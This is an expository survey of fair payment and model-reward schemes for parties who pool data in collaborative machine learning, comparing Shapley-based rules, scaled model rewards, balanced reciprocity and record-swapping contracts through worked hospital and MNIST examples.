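The joint model's value cancels out of the net payment, so overlap between the two parties' data doesn't affect it. Suppose a hospital can train a model worth 10 alone and a clinic can train one worth 2. If the clinic's records only repeat the hospital's, the joint model is worth 10. The clinic pays 8 for its improvement and the hospital pays nothing. If the records complement each other perfectly, the joint model is worth 12. The clinic then pays 10 and the hospital 2, so the clinic's net payment is again 8. Under the 2019 rule, the clinic's payment differs slightly between the two cases, at about 5.8 in the first and 6 in the second.

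Overlap starts to affect payments when a third party joins. A and C alone would exchange information with no net payment, and each would end up with 12. When B joins, C can get the shared information from either A or B, so it pays A only 3, while A still pays C 6. A's model is no better than before, and A is 3 worse off. C ends up with 18 instead of 12, and B with 9 instead of the 6 it had alone.

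### When a party can't afford its bill

A hospital may not have 3 to spend. Nguyen and colleagues let it take a weaker model for a smaller bill. Each party i has a budget bᵢ and a factor λᵢ between 0 and 1. The factor multiplies all of the party's payments and also the improvement in its model, which is then worth

v(i) + λᵢ [v(N) − v(i)].

Using one factor for all of a party's suppliers means that a limited budget reduces each supplier's payment by the same proportion. Nguyen and colleagues also require that a party who can afford the best model gets it, and that a party who can't spends its whole budget. These conditions determine every λᵢ, and solving a linear programme that maximises total payments within the budgets gives their values.

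The factors interact, because a party can spend what it earns. Suppose none of the three hospitals has any money. C's λ is 1, so it owes A and B 3 each. A can spend the 3 it earns from C, which covers half of its bill of 6, so A's λ is ½ and its model is worth 9. The same is true of B. C receives 3 from each and pays 3 to each, so the payments cancel out, and C gets the full model worth 12. Nguyen and colleagues prove that at least one party always gets the full model. They suggest making a weaker model by training the party's own model further on the pooled data and stopping once it reaches the right score. A party that doesn't need the best model can also name the performance it wants and pay for no more than that.

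A ends up with 9 here, the same as when it had money and paid 3 for the full model. Under the rule, a party ends up with the value of its model plus what others pay it, minus what it pays them. If it can't afford part of its bill, its model is worth less by exactly that amount. A hospital that could pay therefore loses nothing by claiming it can't, unless the parties it would have paid then have less to spend on its data. C bears the loss, since it would have received 6 and now receives nothing. The models of A and B are also each worth 3 less than they could be, even though better ones could be copied for free.

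Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* that some hospitals and universities are not allowed to buy or sell data for profit. In the exchange they propose, each party shares a fraction of its dataset with each of the others, and the credit it earns for improving their models has to match what it receives. Sharing nothing would satisfy this, so they also require that no group of parties could all do better by trading among themselves. They prove that such an exchange exists under broad conditions. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, give an efficient approximate method for finding one when the data overlap, and prove that no efficient method exists for complementary data unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. The λ factors are much easier to compute, because each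 scales a fixed list of payments.

### Five holders of handwritten digits

Nguyen and colleagues tried their rule on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They divided the training images among five parties by digit. One party had only the 0s, and the others had 1–2, 0–3, 3–5 and 6–9. The value of a model was its accuracy on 10,000 separate images, and one unit of accuracy was worth one unit of money. The party with 0–3 had everything that the parties with 0 and 1–2 had, and the party with 3–5 also had the 3s. Only one party had the digits 6 to 9.

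When all budgets were zero, the parties owed each other the following amounts, in percentage points of accuracy. Each row is a payer. The last column shows each payer's total bill in a second run, in which party 0 had a budget of 30 points and the others still had none.

| Payer | To 0 | To 1–2 | To 0–3 | To 3–5 | To 6–9 | Total, no budgets | Total, party 0 has 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
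| 0 | – | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 40.2 |
| 1–2 | 1.2 | – | 2.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 24.0 |
| 0–3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – | 10.7 | 22.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 9.2 | – | 22.8 | 41.4 | 54.3 |
| 6–9 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 20.2 | 22.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |

A party's total payment equals the improvement in its model. Party 6–9 received the best model in both runs, so its row shows full payments. Recognising 0s is worth about 10 points, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images. Party 6–9 paid party 0 about half of that, 4.8 points, because party 0–3 could also supply the 0s. Party 0–3 paid party 0 nothing because it already had the 0s.

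With no budgets, party 0's model improved by 8.9 points, to roughly 19%, since a model that has seen only 0s is right about one time in ten. The budget of 30 raised it to about 50%. The other parties also gained, because party 0 now paid them more and they spent the money on better models. Party 3–5, for example, improved by 54.3 points instead of 41.4. All of the 30 ended up with party 6–9, the only party whose model had no room left to improve. The other four parties gained about 59 extra points of accuracy in total, nearly twice the money that went in.

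When the budgets had no limit, every party received the best model. Party 6–9 earned the most, and party 0–3 did better than parties 0 and 1–2. As a rough calculation, if each digit counts for 10 points and data from any one party that has it is enough to learn it, the formula gives payments of −75, −50, 0, +25 and +100 points for the five parties in the order of the table. On the same data, the 2019 rule gave −41, −26, −2, +12 and +58.

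### Why the two rules disagree

The gap also appears when Nguyen and colleagues divide the CIFAR-10 photographs among four parties by subject, without budget limits. The payments are about +25, +3, −20 and −8 points under their 2022 rule, and about +15, +1, −12 and −4 under the 2019 rule. Which parties pay and which earn is the same under both rules, but the sums are much larger under the 2022 rule.

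In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the 2019 rule divides each party's charge among all the parties, including the one that paid it. A is charged 6 and gets back 7/30 of it, or 1.4. B also receives 1.4, although its records did not improve A's model, and C receives 3.2. C keeps 3.2 of its own charge and pays A and B 1.4 each. Under the 2022 rule, C receives A's whole 6.

The two rules also treat a party without data differently. Suppose a fourth hospital, D, has no records but wants the model. D is a dummy party in v, but in the 2019 value function D adds its own gain to every coalition it joins, so it receives part of the pool because it wants the model.

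| Rule | A | B | C | D's payment if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees totalling 12, divided by Shapley value | −1 | −1 | +2 | 3 |
| Ohrimenko and colleagues | −1.8 | −1.8 | +3.6 | 7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | −3 | −3 | +6 | 12 |

Nguyen and colleagues show how much depends on the last column. Keep balance, symmetry and linearity, and let a dummy party pay some other amount. The rule is then

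pᵢ = α [φᵢ − v(N)/n],

and a dummy party pays αv(N)/n. Setting α to 1 gives the equal fees in the table, and setting it to n gives their own rule. Setting it to 0 means that nobody pays anybody. Every rule in this family with α of 0 or more also has the three fairness properties on the 2019 list, as long as extra data never lower v. That list is too short to single out a fair payment. The longer one does so only because its dummy party axiom names a price.

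The best argument for charging D the full 12 is consistency. An outside buyer who pays 12 and a member who contributes nothing are in the same position, and if members paid less, every buyer would ask to become one. D's 12 would also go to A, B and C as 3, 3 and 6, just as an outside buyer's money would. But this assumes that the outside buyer pays the model's whole value. A buyer who did would gain nothing from the purchase and have no particular reason to make it. Sellers can usually charge that much only if they know what the product is worth to the buyer and the buyer has no alternative. The 2019 rule lets D keep 5 of the 12. This can be defended because D's use of the model creates value too, since the 12 wouldn't exist if D didn't want the model. The dispute is therefore about who should benefit from the fact that copying the model costs nothing. Nguyen and colleagues give all of that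 benefit to the suppliers, which explains the size of the payments under their rule.

Larger payments also magnify errors, because the difference between two parties' payments is n times the difference between their Shapley values. Nguyen and colleagues split 20,000 film reviews at random among five parties, 4,000 each, and one party earned about 7 points while another paid about 3. Randomly split datasets are equally valuable on average, so these payments reflect chance in the split and the training run. Under the 2019 rule, the same luck earned about 4 points.

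### One price for accuracy

When the parties share a single task, both rules convert accuracy into money at one fixed rate for everybody. The first weakness is that this rate is the same at every level of accuracy. Suppose the hospitals may use a model only if it is as good as the one that A and C train together. Smaller improvements are then worthless, and the Shapley values become 2, 2 and 8. The rule of Nguyen and colleagues now gives −6, −6 and +12, twice the earlier amounts, although the records and models haven't changed. Putting the true monetary value of each model into v fixes this, since the theorem doesn't depend on a constant rate.

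Payments can also depend on what accuracy counts as worth nothing. Agarwal and colleagues note that random guessing is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, so 50% accuracy should be worth nothing. Suppose someone forgets this and adds 12 to the value of every hospital's model and every joint model. Under the 2022 rule, the payments among the three hospitals stay the same, because the addition raises nφᵢ and v(N) equally. Under the 2019 rule, they shrink to −1.3, −1.3 and +2.6. But the 2022 rule would double the bill for D, which has no data, to 24.

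A harder problem is that accuracy isn't worth the same to everyone. Suppose A treats a third as many of the relevant patients as B or C, so any model is worth a third as much to A. A's own model is then worth 2 to it, and the full model is worth 4. At the common rate, A still pays 3 for an improvement worth 2, so it would do better to stay out. The guarantee that nobody loses by joining holds only if every party values accuracy at the common rate.

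One solution is to compute each party's bill at its own rate. A then pays 2 to C instead of 6, and the other payments stay the same. The net amounts are +1 for A, −3 for B and +2 for C. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed another solution in *You Get What You Give*. Each party receives its Shapley share of the total value that all parties get from the model, minus the value of its own copy. If all parties value the model equally, this equals nφᵢ − v(N). In the changed example, the net amounts are +3 for A, −5 for B and +2 for C.

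The two methods differ because the second gives A some credit for information in B's model that B could have supplied itself. B gets the same kind of credit from A's model, and at equal rates the two credits cancel, but they don't when B's model is worth three times as much as A's. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that the second method can leave a party worse off than training alone when the parties' data differ in relevance to one another. For example, clinic X can train a model worth 6 for its own task. Clinic Y's records would work just as well for that task but add nothing to X's own records, and X's records are useless for Y's task. The second method still gives Y half the credit for X's model, so X pays 3 and gains nothing. If X were billed only for its improvement, it would pay 0.

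Either method depends on what accuracy is worth to each party. Agarwal and colleagues treat that amount as private to each buyer, and *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* also gives every buyer its own valuation and budget. A party that pays according to its own rate has a reason to understate it. Rates also reflect wealth. If B can pay more for a given improvement than a poorer hospital can, contributors are paid more for records that help B than for records that help the poorer hospital, even if both sets of records save the same number of lives.

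Hu and colleagues derive the rate at which payments earn extra model reward instead of fixing it. A party that supplies a fraction f of the total contribution receives 1/(1 − f) in extra model reward for each unit it pays. A party with half of the contribution gets 2, and a party that contributed nothing gets 1. Each payment goes only to the other parties, which avoids the refund in the 2019 rule. But their formula for a party's final position adds money to model reward as if the two had the same units, so somebody still has to decide how much money equals a unit of reward. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* raised the same doubt in 2019. It is uncertain how to set an exchange rate between data and money, and people in some surveys felt that the two can't be exchanged at all.

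## Paying with better or worse models instead of money

Some groups avoid setting an exchange rate by using no money at all. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) cites legal limits on selling patient records, as well as ethical norms and funding rules that often keep academics from treating data as a commercial asset. Such groups can still reward members with better or worse models.

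### Scaling the model to the contribution

The simplest scheme would give each party a model worth its Shapley value. A, B and C would get models worth 3, 3 and 6. A and B would then be worse off than if they had trained alone, C would gain nothing, and nobody would get the model worth 12 that their records make possible. Sim and colleagues therefore set these conditions for the value rᵢ of party i's model:

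- Feasibility: no party's model is worth more than v(N), because a better one would need data that nobody has.
- Weak efficiency: at least one party gets the full model, worth v(N).
- Individual rationality: no party gets a worse model than it could train alone, so rᵢ ≥ v(i).
- Fairness: the rewards satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom, strict desirability and strict monotonicity.

Their formula is

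rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ_max)^ρ × v(N),

where φ_max is the largest Shapley value in the group and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the group chooses. The party with the largest Shapley value always gets the full model. At ρ = 1, the other parties' rewards are proportional to their Shapley values. Lowering ρ moves their rewards closer to v(N), because a fraction raised to a smaller power is closer to 1.

Proportional rewards can violate individual rationality. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two parties can train models worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. At ρ = 1, the second party gets a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is worse than the one it can train alone. The group has to lower ρ to about 0.92 for the second party's reward to match that model.

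The three hospitals get the following models:

| ρ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12 | 29 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

At ρ = 1, C's model doubles in value, while A and B gain nothing. A ρ of about 0.415 gives A and B models worth 9 each, which is what they ended up with under the payment rule of Nguyen and colleagues. At ρ = 0, everyone gets the full model, including a hospital that submits an empty file. This breaks the null player axiom, so Sim and colleagues count only a positive ρ as fair. For any positive ρ, however small, that hospital gets a worthless model.

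Overlap limits how high ρ can be. If a third hospital held the same information as A and B, each of the three would have a Shapley value of 2. At ρ = 1, they would get models worth 4, less than the 6 their own models are worth. To avoid this, ρ could be at most 0.63. With ten such hospitals, the limit would be 0.30.

Sim and colleagues also tested the scheme on artificial data. One party's records covered the whole range of an important variable, and the other two parties' records each covered half. The first party got the full model at every ρ. The other two got better models as ρ fell, until the third party's model was as good as the one it could have got by leaving with the second party. Below that value of ρ, no subgroup had a reason to break away.

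C's model is worth 12 in every row of the table, so C gives up only its lead over A and B when the group lowers ρ. That matters if the three compete for patients or if C resents equal treatment. Sim and colleagues write that the top contributor must be somewhat "altruistic" in this case, since its own model has no room to improve. No axiom fixes ρ. Sim and colleagues excluded money partly because the parties could dispute the amount, but the parties can dispute ρ just as easily.

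### How to make a model worse

Sim and colleagues weaken A's model by adding random noise to the other hospitals' data. If the model predicts how diabetes will progress, they add random errors to the progression scores in the other hospitals' records and leave A's own records unchanged. With no noise, A gets the full model, and with unlimited noise, A's model learns nothing from the other hospitals. They search for the amount of noise that gives the model the required value. Because A's own records stay clean, A can't improve the model by training it on them again. A group could instead train A's model on only part of the pooled records, but the number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of records, and perhaps none of them would produce a model of exactly the right value.

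The scheme controls a measure of how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which doesn't always match the model's accuracy. Sim and colleagues divided records of 442 diabetes patients, and separately a set of Californian house prices, among three parties in many ways. Parties usually predicted better with their reward than with a model trained only on their own data, but about 15% of the time they predicted worse. Individual rationality by this measure therefore doesn't guarantee that a hospital's predictions will improve. The rewards can also differ little in accuracy. In a test with ten parties and ρ = 0.5, most parties' models predicted nearly as well as the full model, possibly because noisy data were already enough.

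### Balanced reciprocity

Scaled Shapley rewards compare each party with the top contributor. They don't compare what two particular parties do for each other. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, add an axiom that does. *Balanced reciprocity* requires each of two parties to gain as much from the other's presence as the other gains from it. If Mᵢ(S) is the value of party i's model when coalition S trains together, then for any two members i and j of S,

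Mᵢ(S) − Mᵢ(S without j) = Mⱼ(S) − Mⱼ(S without i).

The balanced contributions property is older than model rewards. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule with this property, as Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) recount in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*. When the hospitals divide a buyer's 12, for example, B's arrival lowers A's share from 6 to 3, and A's arrival would lower B's share by the same amount. Models can be copied, so Filter and colleagues replace efficiency with weak efficiency, which leads to a different rule.

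They compute the rewards from smaller coalitions up to larger ones:

1. A party on its own, or outside the coalition, has the model it can train alone.
2. For each larger coalition S, pick any member j and provisionally give it v(S). The equation above then determines every other member's reward, because the rewards in smaller coalitions are already known.
3. If any of these rewards is more than v(S), lower all of them by the same amount until the largest equals v(S).

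For the three hospitals, the results are:

| Hospitals training together | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| B and C | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In the last row, if A provisionally gets 12, B gets 12 and C gets 18. No model can be worth 18, so all three rewards drop by 6. A's model is therefore worth 12 when A trains with C alone and 6 once B joins. These rewards happen to match scaled Shapley rewards at ρ = 1.

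Only one rule satisfies balanced reciprocity together with feasibility, weak efficiency and the condition that outsiders keep their own models. If there were two, there would be a smallest coalition S in which they differ. They agree on all smaller coalitions, so balanced reciprocity makes the gap between any two members' rewards in S the same under both rules. If the second rule gives one member more than the first does, it must therefore give every member more by the same amount. But weak efficiency means that someone already receives v(S) under the first rule, so the second would give that member more than v(S), which feasibility forbids. Filter and colleagues omit feasibility from their theorem, but the proof needs it. Without it, rewards of 12, 12 and 18 would also qualify.

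#### Where the scaled Shapley rule fails

Filter and colleagues give an example in which scaled Shapley rewards violate the axiom. Three parties have non-overlapping data worth 1, 2 and 3, and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' values. The rewards are listed in the order of the parties.

| Parties training together | Balanced reciprocity | Scaled Shapley, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2, 3 | 1.5, 3 |
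| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 | 1.33, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4, 5 | 3.33, 5 |
| All three | 3, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |

Under the scaled Shapley rule, party 1's presence improves party 3's model from 5 to 6, but party 3's presence improves party 1's model only from 1.5 to 2. Choosing another ρ doesn't fix this imbalance. A ρ of about 0.585 gives party 1 the right reward of 2 when it trains with party 2, but about 2.10 instead of 2 when it trains with party 3.

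Balanced reciprocity has its own drawbacks. In an example with four parties, party 2 gets a model worth 7 when it trains with parties 3 and 4, but only 5 when party 1 joins. Parties 3 and 4 need party 2 to get from 6 to 9, but once party 1 joins, the other three can reach 9 without party 2. If the joint model of parties 1 and 3 then improves from 4 to 5 and nothing else changes, neither of them gets a better model in the full group, and party 2's falls from 5 to 4. This violates strict monotonicity as Sim and colleagues define it, so Filter and colleagues use weaker versions of strict monotonicity and strict desirability.

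Like party 2, A loses because a newcomer can replace it. But in the example with four parties, the newcomer's model improves by 4 and party 3's by 3. When B joins A and C, A's model loses half its value, B's stays at 6 and C's stays at 12.

### A fairness demand or a measure of bargaining power?

Filter and colleagues give two arguments for balanced reciprocity. First, they compare it to trade, in which neither side should end up significantly better off at the other's expense. Second, if party i benefits party j far more than j benefits i, then i can threaten to leave and force concessions from j. Equal benefits mean that neither party has more power over the other.

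Casajus and colleagues also regard Myerson's condition as a statement about fairness, and they find additivity less plausible as one. They have a point, since "you gain from me what I gain from you" is something two hospital directors could say to each other.

The case of the three hospitals is harder for the axiom. C gains nothing from A's presence, because B supplies the same information, so the axiom doesn't let A gain anything from C's presence. The same holds for B and C. Every pair is balanced, but A and B together raise the value of C's model from 6 to 12 and get nothing for it. If A and B registered as a single party, the rule would give the full model to both that party and C. Scaled Shapley rewards at ρ = 1 would change in the same way. The hospitals would have the same records and patients, and the only difference would be that A and B could withhold the shared information together.

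This suggests that, among replaceable parties, the axiom measures bargaining power. It is based on what each party would lose if another left while everyone else stayed, and that loss depends on whether a substitute is available. The rule removes C's leverage over A only by making A's model so weak that A would lose nothing if C left.

Whether that is a fault depends on what one expects of fairness. The political philosopher John Rawls denied that giving people what their threats can win them is a conception of justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes him as saying that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society. Rawls was writing about the basic terms of a society, and a contract among hospitals might reasonably meet a lower standard. But the trade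 analogy doesn't support giving A less either, because giving A a full copy wouldn't leave C worse off unless the two compete.

The axiom looks much better between two parties. In the earlier example, the hospital's model is worth 10 alone, the clinic's is worth 2, and their joint model is worth 12. The hospital gains 2, so the clinic also gains 2 and gets a model worth 4. The clinic is as well off as under the 2022 payment rule, where it paid 8 for the full model. The hospital is worse off by 8, because the clinic gets a worse model instead of paying the hospital.

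### Counting ratios or records

In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter and colleagues keep the formula with ρ but measure contributions differently. When party i joins coalition S, its contribution is the relative improvement, v(S ∪ {i})/v(S) − 1, or 0 if S has no value, as when i arrives first. They argue that doubling a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% is more meaningful than improving a strong one from 90% to 92%. The ordinary Shapley value already rewards the first improvement more, since 10 points is more than 2, and using ratios widens the difference, although they claim that the ordinary value would reward the second more.

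For the three hospitals, C doubles the model's value in the four orders where A or B arrives before it, so its average is 2/3. A doubles it only in the order C, A, B, so its average is 1/6, as is B's. At ρ = 1, A and B would get models worth 3, less than they have alone. They get 6 again only when ρ falls to 0.5, where the ordinary Shapley value would give them 8.5. This fits the claim by Filter and colleagues that ratios give less weight to redundant data, but redundant parties may not see that as an advantage. The formula also fails when all parties hold the same information, because nobody improves anyone else's model, so every average is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero.

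The ratio rule satisfies the same conditions as the 2020 scheme, except that its versions of strict desirability and strict monotonicity are slightly weaker. Filter and colleagues conclude that these conditions don't determine a single rule, and they leave open what the full set of acceptable rules is. A group that adopts the conditions therefore still has to decide whether to measure contributions by differences or ratios.

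Hakim and colleagues avoid value functions and count records. In their *fair-exchange contract*, each pair of parties swaps as many records as the smaller of the two has collected. A party that collects xᵢ records ends up with

tᵢ = xᵢ + Σ min(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other parties j. If three hospitals have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 records, they end up with 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000. These are the rewards of 3, 5 and 6 from the example of balanced reciprocity, and the match is no accident. When data don't overlap and values simply add up, each party gains min(xᵢ, xⱼ) from the other's presence, so one-for-one exchange satisfies the axiom.

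The contract's main purpose is to encourage the parties to collect data. If three other parties have more records than a given party, each new record that party collects brings it three more, so it has four times as much reason to collect. Hakim and colleagues prove that the parties can reach a stable set of choices that is at least as good for everyone as any other stable set. Compared with those choices, no other amounts under the contract would make one party better off without making another worse off.

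A coordinator who wants to recommend these amounts has to ask the parties about their costs and needs. The parties have no reason to lie if the coordinator can enforce the recommendations, or at least withhold data from anyone who falls short. If it can do neither, they may have reason to lie. In one example, a party that needs 10 records should collect 6 and its partner 4. If the party pretends to need none, the coordinator tells the partner to collect 8. The party then collects 5 and swaps them for 5 of the partner's, so it gets its 10 records by collecting 5 instead of 6.

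Hakim and colleagues assume that all records are equally useful and that no two parties hold the same ones. They list overlap as an open problem. If A, B and C each had the same number of records, one-for-one exchange would give all three the full model. A and B would swap records that help neither of them, but the other's joining wouldn't make either of them worse off.

### Wasted value and free riding

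At ρ = 1, the hospitals' models are worth 12 less in total than three full copies, and nobody receives the difference, whereas a money payment between hospitals would at least go to one of them. In medicine, the loss falls on patients. People treated at A get less accurate predictions because A's records resemble B's, which the patients had no part in deciding.

The usual objection to giving every party the full model is that they would then collect less data. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) analyses parties that collect the same kind of data at different costs. Each collects data until the gain in accuracy from more is no longer worth the cost. If everybody receives the model trained on all the data, only the party with the lowest cost collects any, and it collects as much as it would alone. The others already benefit from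 more data than they would have paid to collect. If the problem is too expensive for any party to tackle alone, nobody collects anything.

Their solution makes the quality of each party's model depend on how much data it contributes. A party that contributes no more than it would collect for itself gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that, each record raises the accuracy of its model by slightly more than the record cost to collect, until the party has the full model. Under their simplified formula for accuracy, ten parties with equal costs would each collect about 2.6 times as much as they would alone, for a total of about 26 times what full sharing produces.

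All the parties also end up with the full model, because in the stable outcome nobody has to carry out the threat of giving them weaker ones. This answers the objection about waste far better than a scheme that actually hands out weaker models. The parties are no better off than if they had worked alone, because the extra data costs them as much as the better model is worth to them. The benefit goes to the people who use the model's predictions, such as patients if the parties are hospitals.

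The result depends on strong assumptions. All records must be equally useful, and the coordinator must know or check what each party's data cost to collect and be able to tell real contributions from padding. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that earlier reward schemes value data exactly as submitted, so a party might raise its reward by duplicating records.

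The free-riding argument also supports rewards only if they depend on something a party can change. Hospitals record much of their data while treating patients, but cleaning and coding the records takes effort, and the threat of a weaker model could encourage that work. But hospital A can't change which patients live nearby. Lowering the value of its model because hospital B treats similar people might push A to look for unusual records, but it mostly penalises A for its location.

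Karimireddy and colleagues mention another reason to hold something back: people contribute less when they merely suspect others of free riding. C might suspect a clinic that sends an empty file, but it has less reason to suspect A, whose records are as useful as C's.

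## Who gets the credit for information that several parties hold

Hospitals A and B have records as useful as C's, but most of the rules described so far leave them with less. The Shapley value splits a buyer's payment of 12 into 3 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. When the hospitals pay each other, money goes from A and B to C, and under model rewards at ρ = 1 only C gets the full model. A and B get less because their records give the model the same information. Neither hospital chose this overlap, and it is disputed whether it justifies paying them less.

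### Overlap without copying

Two parties' data overlap when both carry the same information that the model can use. The value function gives a measure of it, the amount by which one party's arrival lowers the other's marginal contribution:

overlap of i and j = v(i) + v(j) − v({i, j}).

The overlap is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 for A and B, and 6 + 6 − 12 = 0 for A and C. If a coalition S has already joined, the calculation uses each party's gain over v(S), since S may hold part of what i and j share. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies value functions with diminishing returns, under which a party's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows, so overlap is never negative.

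It comes in three forms:

- Full duplicates: any coalition S without i and j does equally well with i, with j or with both, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i, j}). A and B fit this description.
- Subsets: j adds nothing once i is present, but i still adds something once j is present. A clinic might hold only records of patients whom a larger hospital also treats.
- Correlated data: each party adds something to the other, but less than it would add alone. Two hospitals that treat different people with similar illnesses are the usual case.

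Whether similar data count as redundant also depends on the value function. In *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019), two of seven parties had almost identical artificial data and received almost identical Shapley values. Under one of the two value functions in that experiment, three similar data points were worth three times as much as one, so a batch of similar points added the same value whether it came first or second.

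The measure can also miss overlap when data are worth more together than apart, as two halves of a password are, because this gain can offset the overlap. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) gives an example in which two inputs carry the same bit about a target, and combining them reveals a second bit that neither input shows by itself. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Each input is worth 1 bit alone and the pair is worth 2, just as if each held a separate bit. The formula therefore gives an overlap of 0 in both cases, and no payment rule that relies only on the value of each coalition can distinguish the two cases.

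Here every party collected its data honestly. Han and colleagues distinguish between redundancy that comes from abundant data and redundancy that a party creates by resubmitting its data under false names. In *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) prove that when an exact copy of a dataset is added, the original and the copy each receive half of the original's total Shapley value. They call this unfair because a middleman could earn half the money just by copying. That objection applies only when one dataset comes from the other, and B's records come from B's own patients.

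### Three ways to divide 12

Suppose a buyer pays 12 for the hospitals' model. Here are three ways to divide it, two of which need scaling so that the payments total 12.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value, scaled | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Leave-one-out value, scaled | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The stand-alone rule pays a party for what its data can do alone, and leave-one-out pays it for what the group would lose without that data. The Shapley value falls between the two because it averages over the orders in which the parties could join. In some orders a party is the first to bring the shared information, and in others it joins after another party has already brought it.

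The differences come from the totals before scaling. The stand-alone rule credits both A and B with the full 6 for the shared information, so it counts twice. Leave-one-out credits neither of them, so the information doesn't count at all. The Shapley value counts it once and divides the credit between them.

The rules give the same payments when only one hospital holds the information, and their payments differ more as more hospitals hold it. The next table adds the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. Each cell shows the payment to each hospital that holds A's information, then the payment to C.

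| Hospitals with A's information | Stand-alone, scaled | Shapley | Banzhaf, scaled | Leave-one-out, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| 2 | 4 and 4 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 12 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 1.7 and 6.9 | 0 and 12 |
| 10 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 6 | 0.02 and 11.8 | 0 and 12 |

Under the stand-alone rule, C's payment shrinks because the other hospitals' records resemble each other, even though they are unrelated to C's. Under leave-one-out, C's payment doubles when a second party holds A's information. C's payment stays the same only in the Shapley column.

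When many hospitals hold the same information, the Banzhaf value gives each of them less credit than the Shapley value does. It weights all coalitions equally, and a hospital gets credit only in the tiny fraction of them that include none of the other holders. Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a map of 50 customers and 20 possible sites for a facility. Compared with the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value ranks a site far from the others higher and a site with several neighbours lower.

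The rules differ less when the overlap is partial. If A and B share only half of their information, the model for all three parties is worth 15. The stand-alone rule pays A, B and C 5 each, the Shapley value pays them 4.5, 4.5 and 6, and leave-one-out pays them 3.75, 3.75 and 7.5.

### Why the Shapley value splits equally

Suppose a model's value comes from separate pieces of information, each worth a fixed amount w to any coalition that has it. In any order of arrival, only the first party to bring a piece adds w. If k parties hold the piece, each is first in 1/k of the orders and so gets w/k on average. By additivity, a party's total is the sum of its shares of all its pieces. A, which holds a piece worth 6 in common with one other party, gets 6/2 = 3, and C, the only holder of a piece worth 6, gets all 6.

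Ay and colleagues find the same split when they measure information in bits. In their simplest example, two inputs share a single bit about the target, and their method credits each input with half a bit. The method also treats combinations of inputs as players, but a combination can join only after its parts. The pair gets no credit because the two inputs together give no more information about the target than either gives alone.

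Another of their examples has three inputs that each carry one bit, where any two determine the third. Any pair gives 2 bits, so no two inputs overlap, but whichever input comes last adds nothing. Each input gets credit for 2/3 of a bit, so equal division applies to more than plain duplicates. If the inputs were data from three hospitals, any two hospitals could do without the third, although no two would hold the same information.

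Holders of the same information always receive equal Shapley values, by symmetry. But their total stays the same as more holders join only if the information is worth the same whatever else the group knows. In the earlier case, A and B hold the same information, and a model has value only if it is as good as the one trained on A's and C's data. Without B, A and C would get 6 each. With B, A and B get 2 each and C gets 8, so the holders' total falls from 6 to 4 and C gains the other 2. C gains because its records are essential, while B's can replace A's.

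### When one party's records lie inside another's

The 2026 paper on truthful reporting by Sim and colleagues gives a numerical example in which one source's data is a subset of another's. Three sources hold points from the Friedman function, a standard artificial test problem. Source 0 has 400 points, source 1 has 300 that no other source has, and source 2 has 250 of source 0's points. A dataset's value is how much learning from it increases the log probability that a model gives to held-back test data.

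| | Source 1, 300 unique points | Source 2, 250 points inside source 0's |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 0.1306 | 0.1346 |
| Value together with source 0 | 0.1647 | 0.1469 |
| Shapley value | 0.049 | 0.042 |

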